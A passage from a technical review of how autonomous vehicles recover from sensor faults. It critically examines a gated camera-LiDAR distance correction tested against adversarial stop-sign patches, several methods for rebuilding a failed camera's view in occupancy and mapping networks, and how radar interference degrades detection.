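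If the residual is at most τ_low, the formula sets g to 0, so the output equals the camera reading exactly, however bad the forecast or the correction is. Choi and colleagues' module also left readings with small residuals unchanged, but it switched over all at once, while this gate opens gradually.

A gradual gate also lets part of a fault through. Suppose that the LiDAR and the corrected distance are both perfect and that the camera is wrong by e metres, with e between 0.2 and 0.6. The output is then still wrong by

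e × (0.6 − e) / 0.4

The remaining error is largest when e is 0.3, where it reaches 22.5 centimetres. Moving the thresholds closer together would reduce it but make the output jump more when the residual varies around them.

### When agreement is misleading

The guarantee depends on the sensors agreeing, but sensors that agree can still be wrong. The examples below use the same thresholds, with distances in metres. The head outputs a correction of −0.3 in all of them except the second.

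| Situation | True distance | Camera | Aligned LiDAR | Corrected distance | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors are about right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| The camera is wrong | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Both see through a glass door to a wall | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| The LiDAR picks up a nearer object | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
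| The LiDAR has no reading | 3.0 | 3.0 | none | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |

Glass can cause the shared error in the third row. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that laser light may pass through a pane or reflect away from it, while a camera mostly captures the scene behind the pane or reflected in it. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) also reports noisy or invalid measurements from both kinds of sensor. In the example, the gate stays closed and the vehicle drives towards the door as if it had twice as much room as it does.

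In their chapter on the wider architecture in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) recommend combining different kinds of sensor so that a single cause is less likely to disable them all. Cameras and LiDAR are different kinds of sensor, but both depend on light, so a single cause could still affect both. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work pays little attention to compound faults, with exceptions such as tests that add noise to the camera and LiDAR at the same time.

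The forecast could reveal some errors shared by both sensors. If both readings suddenly jump from 1.5 to 3.0 metres, the new distance is far from the forecast. But the gate uses only the residual between camera and LiDAR, so it doesn't detect the jump. The vehicle's own motion provides a third source of distance in the framework, which could help show which sensor is wrong. Tsai and colleagues use it mainly in training and leave it out of the gate to save computing time.

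### When the LiDAR is wrong or missing

The gate opens whenever the sensors disagree, even if the camera is right. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using predictions over time as additional evidence of which sensor is wrong when a camera and a radar disagree. Sensors can also disagree when neither is faulty. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) gives the example of a reflective road sign that appears clearly in the camera image but returns few LiDAR points. Stop signs are normally reflective, so this could happen in the task that Tsai and colleagues chose.

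The sensors can also disagree because the LiDAR updates less often than the camera. Quanser gives the LiDAR's rate as 5 to 15 scans per second, while the camera produces about 50 readings per second. At 5 scans per second, the latest scan can be almost 0.2 seconds old, and a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second can get up to 40 centimetres closer to the sign before the next one. Unless the software compensates for this movement, g can rise to 0.5 with the assumed thresholds even though both sensors are accurate. At 15 scans per second, the difference is at most about 13 centimetres and the gate stays closed.

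A false activation does less harm here than in a system that switches to the LiDAR distance. In the fourth row of the table, the LiDAR is off by 80 centimetres, but the output is off by only 30. If the head detected that the camera was working correctly and output a correction of zero, an open gate would change nothing. However, training also rewards the head for staying close to the LiDAR when the sensors disagree, which is the wrong behaviour if the LiDAR is at fault.

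The guarantee no longer holds when the LiDAR has no reading. The algorithm then sets g to 1 and uses the corrected distance, so even a healthy camera reading passes through the head, and nothing checks the result. Setting g to 0 instead would preserve healthy readings but leave every camera fault uncorrected. The vehicle could also slow down when the LiDAR reading is missing, since it has lost the sensor it uses to decide when to trust the camera.

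Tsai and colleagues don't report how often the gate opens in normal driving, but results for another detector on the QCar platform suggest that false alarms could be common. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri trained classifiers to recognize when a laser was blinding the depth camera. The precision and recall of their best classifier imply that it flagged about 22% of normal samples. In a separate test, they chose a better threshold, which reduced the false alarm rate to 4% without missing an attack. At 20 decisions a second, a 4% rate would still produce almost one false alarm per second.

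### Errors on recorded drives

For the offline tests, Tsai and colleagues recorded 67,821 samples in 13 drives totaling about 23 minutes. They tested on two or three of the drives (about 20%). They corrupted the camera data with false offsets, lowered confidence values and blackouts at three strengths, then compared each method's output with the clean recording.

| Method | Weak corruption | Medium | Strong |
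|---|---|---|---|
| Gated correction | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.323 |
| NHITS, another neural forecaster | 0.144 | 0.300 | 0.498 |
| Chronos-2 alone | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Extended Kalman filter | not reported | not reported | 0.450 |
| LiDAR alone | not reported | not reported | 0.600 |

The gated correction had the lowest error at every corruption strength. Under strong corruption, it improved on the corrected distance alone, which had an error of 0.362. This improvement is the best evidence for mixing in the raw reading instead of always using the correction.

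In their abstract, Tsai and colleagues claim an error reduction of up to 35% under strong corruption. That figure is relative to the two best forecasters, NHITS and Chronos-2. Relative to the Kalman filter, the reduction is 28%. The most important comparison for a recovery module is with no correction, but they do not report the error of the corrupted camera signal.

The training experiments only hint at how large the uncorrected error was. Training a head only to leave clean readings unchanged and keep corrections small does little to teach it to repair corrupted readings, so its error of 0.393 may be close to that of the uncorrected signal. If so, the full method removed only about 18% of the error. But this is a guess, because a head trained this way can still change corrupted readings in unexpected ways. The much higher error of 0.588 without training to keep corrections small suggests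 that this happened.

The results also raise doubts about how well the module preserves healthy readings. Under strong corruption, its average absolute error was 0.283, not much lower than its root mean square error of 0.323. If only a share p of the readings has any error, then

average absolute error ≤ √p × root mean square error

so p is at least (0.283/0.323)², or 77%. The corruption may have covered most of the test data, or the module may have changed many correct readings. Another possibility is that the offline test scored forecasts instead of current readings, since it used a horizon of 16 readings, or 0.32 seconds. Tsai and colleagues write that the correction does not degrade performance on clean data, but they report no error for clean data.

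They also checked whether larger changes to a reading indicate an attack. For the fully trained head, the area under the curve was 0.576, little better than guessing. A module that repaired only corrupted readings should score much higher.

### A reference from the same camera

These tests use the depth camera's readings from before the researchers added corruption as the correct values, or pseudo-ground truth. This favours methods that keep the camera reading. If the camera always measures 10 centimetres too far, a module that passes its reading through has a measured error of zero, while a perfect LiDAR has a measured error of 10 centimetres.

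The LiDAR's error of 0.600 therefore measures how far its readings are from the camera's, not from the true distance. Tsai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the LiDAR's sparse returns and low angular resolution, which is plausible for a small single-plane sensor. But their data can't show how much of the difference comes from the camera, or from the LiDAR measuring a different object. Measuring a few distances with a tape would have helped separate these causes.

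If the residual in clean driving follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the assumed thresholds would open the gate at least partly for 74% of clean readings and fully for 32%. Raising τ_low to 1.2 metres would reduce false activations to about 5%, but the gate would ignore any camera error smaller than 1.2 metres. The actual rates may be lower if the alignment step shrinks the residual, but the paper doesn't give the thresholds and measurements needed to calculate them.

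The choice of baselines is another weakness. Tsai and colleagues note that the Kalman filter they compare against doesn't specifically handle intermittent corruption. Wang and colleagues' cruise-control filter handled it by discarding flagged readings, and a version that discards readings when LiDAR disagrees would have been a fairer baseline.

An even simpler alternative is to take the last good distance and subtract how far the vehicle has driven since then. This works only because the sign doesn't move. On a straight approach at 2 metres per second, a 5% error in speed makes the distance wrong by only 30 centimetres after 3 seconds.

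### The stop-sign trials

In the closed-loop test, the QCar 2 drove around an indoor map and had to stop at stop signs. Once the camera had reliably detected a sign, the researchers overlaid the sign with an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to keep a detector from recognizing an object. The patch stayed for 0.5 to 3 seconds, when the vehicle should have been braking.

In preliminary trials, patches covering 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a successful stop, while patches covering 90% or more always did. The main trials used at least 90% coverage. This left so little of the sign visible that plain cardboard might have had the same effect, so the result may also apply to a sign blocked by a passing lorry.

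A stop counted as successful only if the vehicle braked and its recorded braking distance was no more than 0.60 metres.

| Condition | Successful stops | Average braking delay in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack, no correction | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The difference between 5 and 24 successes is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 80% success rate has a wide margin of error because it comes from 30 stops. The braking delays are less informative because they exclude failed stops, and the average for attacks without correction comes from only five stops.

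The paper's text describes ten runs per condition with two stops in each, which makes 20 stops, but the table and the statistical details give 30. The correct number is probably 30, because the paper reports 24 successes. The paper also doesn't compare driving with and without the correction when there is no attack, so the trials can't show whether false activations cause late or unnecessary braking.

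It is also unclear how the correction helped the vehicle stop. The patch makes the detector miss the sign, so there is no camera distance to correct. The formula for the corrected distance needs that reading, and Tsai and colleagues don't explain what replaces it. The decision to brake also depends on how many times the vehicle has detected the sign, which correcting the distance alone would not change. The trials show that the vehicle stopped more often with the complete system, but not which part of the system was responsible.

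### Why long attacks still succeeded

The six remaining failures occurred mainly in attacks lasting about 3 seconds, which Tsai and colleagues explain is longer than the module can keep recovering the distance. The researchers chose the durations uniformly at random between 0.5 and 3 seconds, so about six of the 30 attacks should have lasted more than 2.5 seconds. If most of the failures were among those six, the module rarely recovered the distance throughout the longest attacks, and the 80% success rate depends heavily on how many short attacks the test included.

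One likely cause is that the forecaster bases its prediction on recent camera readings without removing the corrupted ones. At 50 readings a second, a 3-second fault adds 150 bad values to its input, and the forecast may start to follow them. Akowuah and colleagues avoided this on their simulated rover by predicting only from readings made before the fault could have begun. Chronos-2 accepts missing values, so a similar remedy would be to blank out every reading for which the gate is open, though the forecast would still become less certain over time.

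### Computing time and scale

The correction ran on a server, which received the vehicle's sensor data over a local network and sent back the braking decision. An average cycle took about 49 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels about 10 centimetres. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may leave less time for recovery on short or turning approaches. They don't report the longest delay, which matters more for safety than the average, or what happens if the network connection fails.

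The forecaster, Chronos-2, does most of the computing, as the head has only 921 parameters. Chronos-2 can't update an earlier forecast when a new reading arrives, so it recalculates the whole forecast. Ansari and colleagues advise that recursive methods, which include the Kalman filter, may be preferable under strict time limits.

The small vehicle can also brake later than a full-size car and still stop in time. *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, an earlier paper by Tsai and Hariri on the same vehicle, multiplies speeds by ten to compare them with real traffic, so 2 metres per second represents 20. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, while the small vehicle needs 25 centimetres to stop from 2, or only 2.5 metres when scaled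 up by ten. A correction that arrives just in time for the QCar 2 could therefore be far too late for a full-size car.

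## Filling in for a camera that has failed

The QCar 2's recovery module had to restore a single distance, but when a whole camera fails, a car loses its view of everything in one direction, including the road surface, lane markings, other vehicles and pedestrians. The failure can also make the other cameras' images less useful, because the driving software usually merges all the images into one overhead map, and a network trained with six cameras may misread the scene when it receives images from only five.

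Much of the research on this problem uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras. The rear camera has a 110-degree field of view, and the other five cover 70 degrees each. The table shows how much of each camera's view its neighbours also cover, calculated as if all six were at one point.

| Missing camera | Overlap with its neighbours | Seen by no other camera |
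|---|---|---|
| Front | 15° on each side | 40° |
| Front left or front right | 15° on each side | 40° |
| Back left or back right | 15° and 20° | 35° |
| Rear | 20° on each side | 70° |

At a distance of 20 metres, a 40-degree gap is about 15 metres wide and a 70-degree gap is 28 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 1.4 degrees, so a group could stand in the gap without appearing in any other image.

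The effect of losing a camera also depends on what that camera usually captures. *FlexMap* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted the road markings and edges in each nuScenes view and found that the front and rear cameras capture more and longer ones than the side cameras do. *HGeo-TopoMap* (2026), which maps how lanes connect, reports the largest loss of accuracy when the front camera is missing.

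### Pixels, features or the overhead map

Software can compensate for a failed camera by generating the missing image, estimating the internal features that a network would have extracted from it, or repairing the overhead map that the network builds from all the views.

Generating pixels gives people an image they can look at, but the image can look realistic and still be wrong. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) describes a generator of seven-camera driving video. At its higher resolution, the video for the two telephoto cameras scored better on image quality than the real recordings, but that score doesn't measure whether a generated street contains the same cars as the real one. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) collects reports of generated scenes with misplaced objects, people with missing body parts and tornadoes on top of cars. Engineers made those scenes to test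 driving software, where an odd scene wastes a test, but an invented object in a repaired camera view could make the car brake unnecessarily.

Generated views also often have no real image to be checked against. *ArbiViewGen* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, generates views from positions where the car has no camera. It works around the missing images by stitching neighbouring images together and training a network to restore the original camera views from the result.

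Features are lists of numbers that a network calculates for each part of an image, for example to represent the edge of a vehicle. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the failed camera's features rather than its picture, because the detector would have to convert a rebuilt picture into features anyway. Rebuilding features also means that the network doesn't have to reproduce details the detector wouldn't use, such as the texture of a wall.

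### How M²-Occ rebuilds the missing features

*M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng et al., 2026) applies this idea to occupancy prediction. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small blocks called voxels and predicts whether each one is empty or contains road, vegetation, a car, a pedestrian or one of a dozen other classes. The paper's grid has 200 × 200 × 16 voxels and reaches 50 metres from the car in each direction, so each voxel is half a metre wide. Unlike a list of detected objects, the grid also includes things that fit no standard box, such as a wall or a kerb.

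M²-Occ adds two modules to an existing occupancy network called SurroundOcc. The first rebuilds the features of the missing view, in much the same way as M-BEV. It assembles a stand-in from three strips:

stand-in = [right edge of the left neighbour | placeholder | left edge of the right neighbour]

The stand-in for the failed camera's features has strips at its edges, taken from the narrow zones where two cameras' views overlap, and a placeholder in the middle. The placeholder is a set of numbers learned in training and used unchanged in every scene. Chen and colleagues write that "there is no clue" to what the middle contains. A decoder, which in M²-Occ is a six-layer transformer, then turns the stand-in into a full set of features. Each part of the middle can draw on both edges, so if there is road at both edges, the decoder can fill in road between them.

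To train the decoder, the researchers hide views from working cameras and compare its output with the features that those cameras really produced. In M-BEV, the loss is

L = L_task + 0.05 × ‖F − U‖

where F stands for the original features, U for the rebuilt ones, and L_task measures the errors in the final output, which in M-BEV is a list of detected objects. The small weight makes useful output matter more than a faithful copy. The researchers who tested the Lexus trained their network on hidden signals in a similar way, but a hidden yaw rate leaves related signals from other sensors. The middle of a camera view often leaves none.

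The second module is a memory of what each class typically looks like in feature form. For each class k, the network learns a typical feature vector m_k. It then adjusts the feature x of each voxel:

new x = x + Σ P(k) m_k

P(k) is the probability that the network assigns to class k. If it assigns a voxel 70% to road and 30% to pavement, the memory adds 0.7 times the typical road vector and 0.3 times the typical pavement vector. Another version stores several vectors per class and gives more weight to the ones that resemble x. Both versions strengthen the network's existing predictions. If the rebuilt features contain no sign of a pedestrian, P(pedestrian) is close to zero and the memory adds almost no pedestrian information.

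### Roads come back, pedestrians don't

Lin and colleagues score the predicted grid by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of voxels occupied in both the predicted and correct grids divided by the number occupied in at least one of them. If 60 voxels are occupied in the predicted grid, 50 in the correct grid and 30 in both, the IoU is 30/80, or 37.5%.

In the October 2026 revision of the paper, M²-Occ raises the IoU with the rear camera missing from 23.51% to 27.87%, a gain of 4.36 points. With five of the six cameras missing, it scores 20.24%, compared with 13.57% for SurroundOcc alone. The original version from March has slightly different results, with gains of 4.93 and 5.01 points. Its tables give the IoU for each class:

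| Class | Rear missing: SurroundOcc | Rear missing: M²-Occ | Front missing: SurroundOcc | Front missing: M²-Occ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 27.5 | 35.0 | 16.4 | 36.2 |
| Pavement | 18.9 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 23.3 |
| Vegetation | 14.9 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Truck | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| Car | 23.2 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Motorcycle | 12.7 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Pedestrian | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
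| Bicycle | 10.9 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Traffic cone | 8.7 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 7.2 |

M²-Occ recovers much of the road but hardly any cars, and its scores for pedestrians and bicycles are lower than with no repair. Losing the front-left camera does little harm, so SurroundOcc's scores in that case, 38.2% for road and 29.0% for cars, provide a rough baseline. Losing the rear camera instead lowers the road score by 10.7 points, of which M²-Occ recovers 7.5, and the car score by 5.8 points, of which it recovers only 0.5. The October version has the same pattern with the rear camera missing, as the road score rises from 28.11% to 34.24% and the pedestrian score falls from 8.68% to 5.96%.

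With the front camera missing, repair raises the average IoU over all 16 classes by 1.44 points, but the road surface alone accounts for 1.24 of them. With five cameras missing, repair raises the average only from 4.99% to 5.04% in the March version. In that case it helps the network detect that something is there but not identify what it is.

Small objects also lose more IoU for a given position error. If a predicted road 14 voxels wide is off by one voxel to the side, its IoU is still 13/15, or 87%. The same error for a pedestrian one voxel wide gives an IoU of zero. This helps explain why the pedestrian scores are low in every column, but not why repair makes them lower.

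Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results for small objects to the limited detail in the overlap zones and the loss of fine detail in the rebuilt features. But a sharper decoder would not solve the problem in the middle of the gap. Two scenes can look identical to the five working cameras even if a child is standing there in only one of them. The stand-in is then the same for both scenes, so the network must produce the same output. If a child is there in one of a hundred such scenes, training favours predicting an empty road.

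A road is different because a flat surface visible on both sides of the gap nearly always continues across it. Large vehicles are an intermediate case. A truck 12 metres long may extend into a neighbouring camera's view, and the software can use the visible end to infer something about the rest. This may be why results improve more for trucks than for cars.

The memory module contributes little. With one camera missing, rebuilding the features raises the IoU from 28.42% to 30.52%, and adding the memory raises it further to 30.66%. In a separate test of the modules, adding the memory lowered the average over classes from 13.79% to 13.55%. The version with several typical vectors per class lowered it to 12.15%, below the 13.21% the network achieved with no repair.

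### Omitted and invented objects

A pedestrian score can fall because the network misses more real pedestrians or because it marks more that aren't there. Suppose that pedestrians fill 100 voxels, and that the network marks 20 of them correctly and 60 other voxels wrongly. The IoU is 20/160, or 12.5%. If a repair makes the network miss three more of the real pedestrian voxels, the IoU falls to 17/160, or 10.6%. If the repair instead makes it wrongly mark 30 more voxels as pedestrian, the IoU falls to 20/190, or 10.5%. Both results are close to the one in the table, but missing a person and detecting one that isn't there have opposite effects on a car's braking.

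The score covers the whole grid, including everything the five working cameras can see. Without repair, the pedestrian score stays between 12.2% and 13.2% whichever camera is missing, so it depends very little on the people that camera would have seen. Counting missed and invented objects only inside the gap would be far more informative.

Lin and colleagues use "hallucinates" approvingly when M²-Occ fills in road and vehicles that resemble the correct grid. Filling in road is reasonable, since the car was driving on one a moment ago, but filling in a vehicle is a guess unless part of it is visible to another camera. The output doesn't distinguish voxels that the decoder filled in from those that a camera observed. The researchers list handling this uncertainty as future work.

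Leaving the gap blank can also mislead the planning software. The grid has no class for "unknown", so if the network finds nothing in a direction where it has no working camera, the software may treat the space as free. A simple mask could mark the affected voxels as unseen, since the direction of each camera is known. The software could still fill in the road there, as long as it didn't take the lack of detected pedestrians as evidence that none were present.

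The repair is also slow. On a workstation graphics card, SurroundOcc takes 0.50 seconds per prediction. M²-Occ takes 0.77 seconds with one camera missing and 1.25 seconds with five, because it rebuilds the views one after another. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 15 metres in 0.77 seconds.

### Object detection recovers more

M-BEV's results look better for vehicles and people. Chen and colleagues added it to PETRv2, a camera-based object detector, and measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects close to their true positions and penalizes false detections.

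| Cameras | PETRv2 | With M-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Rear missing | 21.8 | 32.1 |
| Front missing | 30.2 | 32.6 |

With all cameras working, PETRv2 scores 39.8, so M-BEV recovers more than half of the loss when the rear camera fails but only a quarter when the front one does. The direction of travel may explain some of the difference. M-BEV also uses earlier images from the neighbouring cameras, and things the car has just passed move from the side views into the rear view. Objects ahead usually appear in the front view first, so the earlier side images rarely contain them.

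Part of the recovery probably comes from objects outside the missing camera's view. Without the rear camera, the average position error of the objects that PETRv2 still detects rises from 0.75 to 1.02 metres. M-BEV reduces it to 0.73 metres, slightly below the error with all six cameras. This suggests that the blank view was worsening the detector's estimates for objects visible to other cameras, and that plausible features prevent this even if they contain no information about the missing view. Chen and colleagues also report that their training improves the detector when no camera is missing, so not all of the gain comes from filling in a lost view.

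The extra time is much shorter than for M²-Occ, at 0.6 milliseconds.

### Extending road lines with SafeMap

Filling in a missing camera's view should work best for things that continue across the gap. *SafeMap* (Hao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that map the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car.

SafeMap reconstructs the missing camera's view and then corrects the overhead map. To reconstruct the view, it places the features of the remaining views side by side and samples them, mostly at points in the views next to the missing one. It can also draw on more distant views, unlike M-BEV, which copies edge strips of a fixed width. To learn the map correction, the network processes each training scene once with all the cameras and once with a camera missing, and the loss penalizes differences between the two sets of overhead features.

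The researchers added SafeMap to two mapping networks, MapTR and HIMap. The scores are again mAP, here for lines close to the correct ones:

| Cameras | MapTR | MapTR with SafeMap | HIMap | HIMap with SafeMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six working | 50.3 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| Front missing | 31.3 | 42.4 | 38.0 | 54.3 |
| Rear missing | 28.5 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

With five cameras missing, MapTR scores 4.0 and SafeMap raises this only to 6.0, so a network can't extend lines that hardly appear in the remaining images. On Argoverse 2, which was recorded with seven cameras, losing the front camera only lowers MapTR's score from 58.7 to 51.5, and SafeMap brings it back to 55.6. Hao and colleagues suggest that the extra camera explains the smaller loss.

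Geometry sets a limit here too. With the front camera missing, the front-left and front-right cameras see nothing within 20 degrees of straight ahead. A line that runs parallel to the car at a sideways distance d therefore disappears from their view at a distance ahead of

d / tan 20° ≈ 2.7 × d

The edge of the car's own lane, 1.75 metres to the side, is visible for less than 5 metres ahead, and a road boundary 5 metres to the side is visible for almost 14 metres. On a straight road, the network can extend both lines correctly. But the visible pieces may look the same if the road bends 20 metres ahead or has a pedestrian crossing there. The results are consistent with this, though the difference is small. With the rear camera missing, SafeMap recovers 59% of MapTR's loss for lane dividers and 48% for crossings.

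SafeMap also measures how much rebuilding the missing view helps. Averaged over the six cases with one missing camera, MapTR scores 39.9. Rebuilding the view raises this to 46.5, but so does correcting the overhead map without rebuilding the view. Using both gives 47.3. A network can therefore get most of the gain by learning to produce a good map from five cameras. A poor replacement for the missing view can be worse than none, since adding a plain average of the other views to the map correction lowered the score from 46.5 to 39.9.

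### Camera images made from LiDAR

LiDAR can measure the area that a failed camera no longer covers, so software that uses it has less to infer. In *Depth- and Semantics-aware Multi-modal Domain Translation*, Cortinhal and Aksoy (2023) use a network called TITAN-Next to generate camera images from LiDAR scans.

The method first uses one network to label each LiDAR point as road, car, person and so on, rather than turning the points directly into colours. TITAN-Next then converts these labels into the label map that the camera view would have and also estimates depth. A third network generates a realistic image from the label map. Using labels made the images much more realistic, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. The distance was 29.6 with the labels and 300.3 without them. Images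 generated from the real camera's own label maps scored 20.4.

To find out whether the right things were in the right places, Cortinhal and Aksoy compared the converted label maps with labels that another network had assigned to the real camera images. The average IoU was 54.8%, up from 31.1% for their earlier version. For individual classes, it was:

| Class | IoU |
|---|---|
| Road | 89.9% |
| Car | 86.6% |
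| Bicycle | 49.1% |
| Person | 38.7% |
| Traffic sign | 30.2% |
| Pole | 20.5% |

Cars score far higher here than in M²-Occ because the laser hits them. The scores come from different tasks and recordings, so they aren't directly comparable, but the repair in M²-Occ left the car score almost unchanged. People remain difficult even with LiDAR. A distant pedestrian may return only a few laser points, and small errors in position take away most of a thin object's score.

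The LiDAR data lacks some of the information a driver needs. The labels have 14 classes, and none of them records colour or whether a lamp is lit. The painting network will therefore show a car's brake lights as on or off depending on which was common in its training images. There is no class for traffic lights, so any signal colour in the picture would also be made up.

The researchers report other flaws, such as broken outlines where vehicles stand close together. The method also processes each moment separately, so an object's appearance can change from one image to the next. TITAN-Next can produce a full panorama, but the scores cover only the part for which the recordings contain real camera images. Generating one image takes about 0.2 seconds.

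Cortinhal says his doctoral thesis aims to recover missing sensor data "to prevent the car from stopping", Agardson reports in *New technology improves self-driving cars during sensor failures*. Cortinhal and Aksoy likewise propose feeding the generated images to the car's sensor fusion and planning software instead of triggering an emergency stop. Their tests evaluate the images, labels and depth, but not how well a detector or a car performs with them.

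A generated image can also cause fusion software to count the same evidence twice. If the LiDAR labelling mistakes a bush for a person, the generated image will also show a person. The software will then treat this as agreement between camera and LiDAR, although both results depend on the same laser points. The image is useful because it has the format that the rest of the software needs, but engineers would have to mark it as derived from LiDAR data to prevent this double counting.

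### Relying on the sensors that remain

The alternative to filling the gap is to train the driving software to work without the missing sensor. The network in *FlexMap* accepts any set of cameras and draws road lines only in the area they cover. It scores 45.3 mAP with the front camera alone and 44.8 with all six. The scores are similar because they count only the area covered by the working cameras. The map from one camera is about as accurate within that area as the map from six, but it shows much less of the surroundings.

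Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, take this approach for detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR. They found that such detectors depend so heavily on LiDAR that they detect nothing without it, even when all six cameras work. Their system, Grace-BEV, keeps two separate routes from the camera images to the overhead map. Route A uses LiDAR to judge how far away things are, and route B uses only the images. A small network looks at the LiDAR features and chooses a weight α between 0 and 1:

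camera map = α × route A + (1 − α) × route B

A second module then uses a learned value, α, to adjust the strength of the camera and LiDAR features in each part of the combined map. α averages 0.81 when all sensors work and about 0.49 when the LiDAR is lost. Zhang and colleagues caution that α does not measure how reliable the LiDAR is, because training sets it to whatever gives the best detections.

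The order of training proved crucial. The researchers start route B from a detector trained only on camera data. They then train the modules that combine the routes, removing the LiDAR from a quarter of the samples and the cameras from another quarter. Finally, they fine-tune the whole system. The table shows the mAP for BEVFusion-MIT, one of the three detectors they modified, and for MEFormer, a larger competing model.

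| Detector | All sensors | All six cameras lost | LiDAR lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, trained with sensors randomly removed | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 |

Removing sensors at random during training was not enough by itself, and it made the detector perform worse when all sensors were working. Grace-BEV avoided that loss and added 0.05 milliseconds to each prediction. MEFormer is still clearly better without LiDAR, but has about twice as many parameters.

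When LiDAR fails, Grace-BEV scores almost the same as the camera-only detector it started from, which reaches 32.6. That is about what one would expect, since it stops a missing sensor from degrading the results from the others but doesn't try to replace the missing data. When all cameras fail, it keeps 93% of its normal score because LiDAR still measures every direction. A car with working LiDAR therefore hardly needs invented camera features to find vehicles and pedestrians, though it would still need a camera to read a traffic light.

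Zhang and colleagues didn't test Grace-BEV on the loss of a single camera, so it can't be compared directly with M²-Occ or M-BEV. M²-Occ and M-BEV also work on cars without LiDAR, where no sensor covers the middle of the missing camera's view and Grace-BEV's approach has no other sensor to rely on. Grace-BEV also fails when the same cause degrades all the sensors. In the heaviest simulated snow, which affected both the cameras and the LiDAR, BEVFusion-MIT scored 0.5, and Grace-BEV raised this to only 2.5.

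## Repairing radar signals damaged by other cars' radars

Interference from another car's radar often damages a radar signal for less than a microsecond, with good measurements just before and after. A recovery module therefore has much more data to work from than when a whole camera fails.

### Distance and speed from a frequency sweep

Most car radars send out a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a sweep or chirp. The echo is a slightly delayed copy, so its frequency lags behind the frequency that the radar is sending by the time it returns. The receiver mixes the two signals, which produces a tone at the difference between them:

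tone frequency = slope of the sweep × 2 × distance / speed of light

The echo from a car 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds. If the sweep's frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, that delay produces a tone of 4 megahertz, and a car 60 metres away produces one of 8 megahertz. The radar samples the mixed signal a few hundred times during each sweep. A Fourier transform then separates the signal into its frequencies, giving a peak for each object at its distance.

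To measure speed, the radar repeats the sweep, for example 128 times. A car approaching at 5 metres per second gets 0.1 millimetres closer in the 20 microseconds between two sweeps. The radar's wavelength is only 3.9 millimetres, so this movement shifts the phase of the tone by about 18 degrees. A second Fourier transform, across the sweeps, converts the phase shifts into speeds. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance along one side and speed along the other.

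### When two sweeps cross

If two radars sweep at different rates, their frequencies can briefly coincide. The other radar's signal then gets through the receiver's filters and appears as a burst in the samples. Yang and Mani, in *Interference Mitigation For AWR/IWR Devices*, a technical note from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, give its length as

burst duration = receiver bandwidth / |difference between the slopes|

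In one example, a bandwidth of 12 megahertz and a slope difference of 40 megahertz per microsecond produce an interference burst that lasts 0.3 microseconds, or about four samples.

Even a short burst of interference can greatly reduce a radar's detection range. The other radar's signal travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of the distance, whereas an echo's falls with the fourth power. The burst also contains many frequencies, so the Fourier transform spreads it over all distances. This raises the noise floor, the background level an echo must exceed to be detected. A second note, Texas Instruments' *Interference Mitigation on the AWR294x Transceiver*, calculates the effect for two radars 10 metres apart when the burst hits 10% of the samples. The noise floor rises by 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power. Because detection range depends on the fourth root of the signal-to-noise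 ratio, a radar that could detect a pedestrian at 60 metres would then detect one only up to 19 metres away.

In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026), Longman, Mardiks and colleagues measured the effect of up to 30 real interfering radars in tests at General Motors. Outdoors, one radar's maximum detection range fell from 200 to 80 metres. The signal-to-noise ratio dropped most when they switched on the last ten interferers, whose sweeps resembled the radar's own.

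A radar with a fixed detection threshold reported many objects that weren't there. A radar whose threshold rises with the surrounding noise reported no false objects, but it missed real ones that returned weak signals.

If another car's radar sweep has the same slope as the radar's own and starts at almost the same moment, the interference becomes a steady tone and looks like a real object. Yang and Mani put the probability of this at about 1% for ten short-range radars that transmit continuously. They consider repair "not very useful" in this case because the interference damages nearly the whole sweep. They recommend randomly changing the phase or timing of the radar's own sweeps, which spreads the ghost object into noise. With 128 sweeps, this weakens the ghost object by about 21 decibels.

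### Finding the damaged samples

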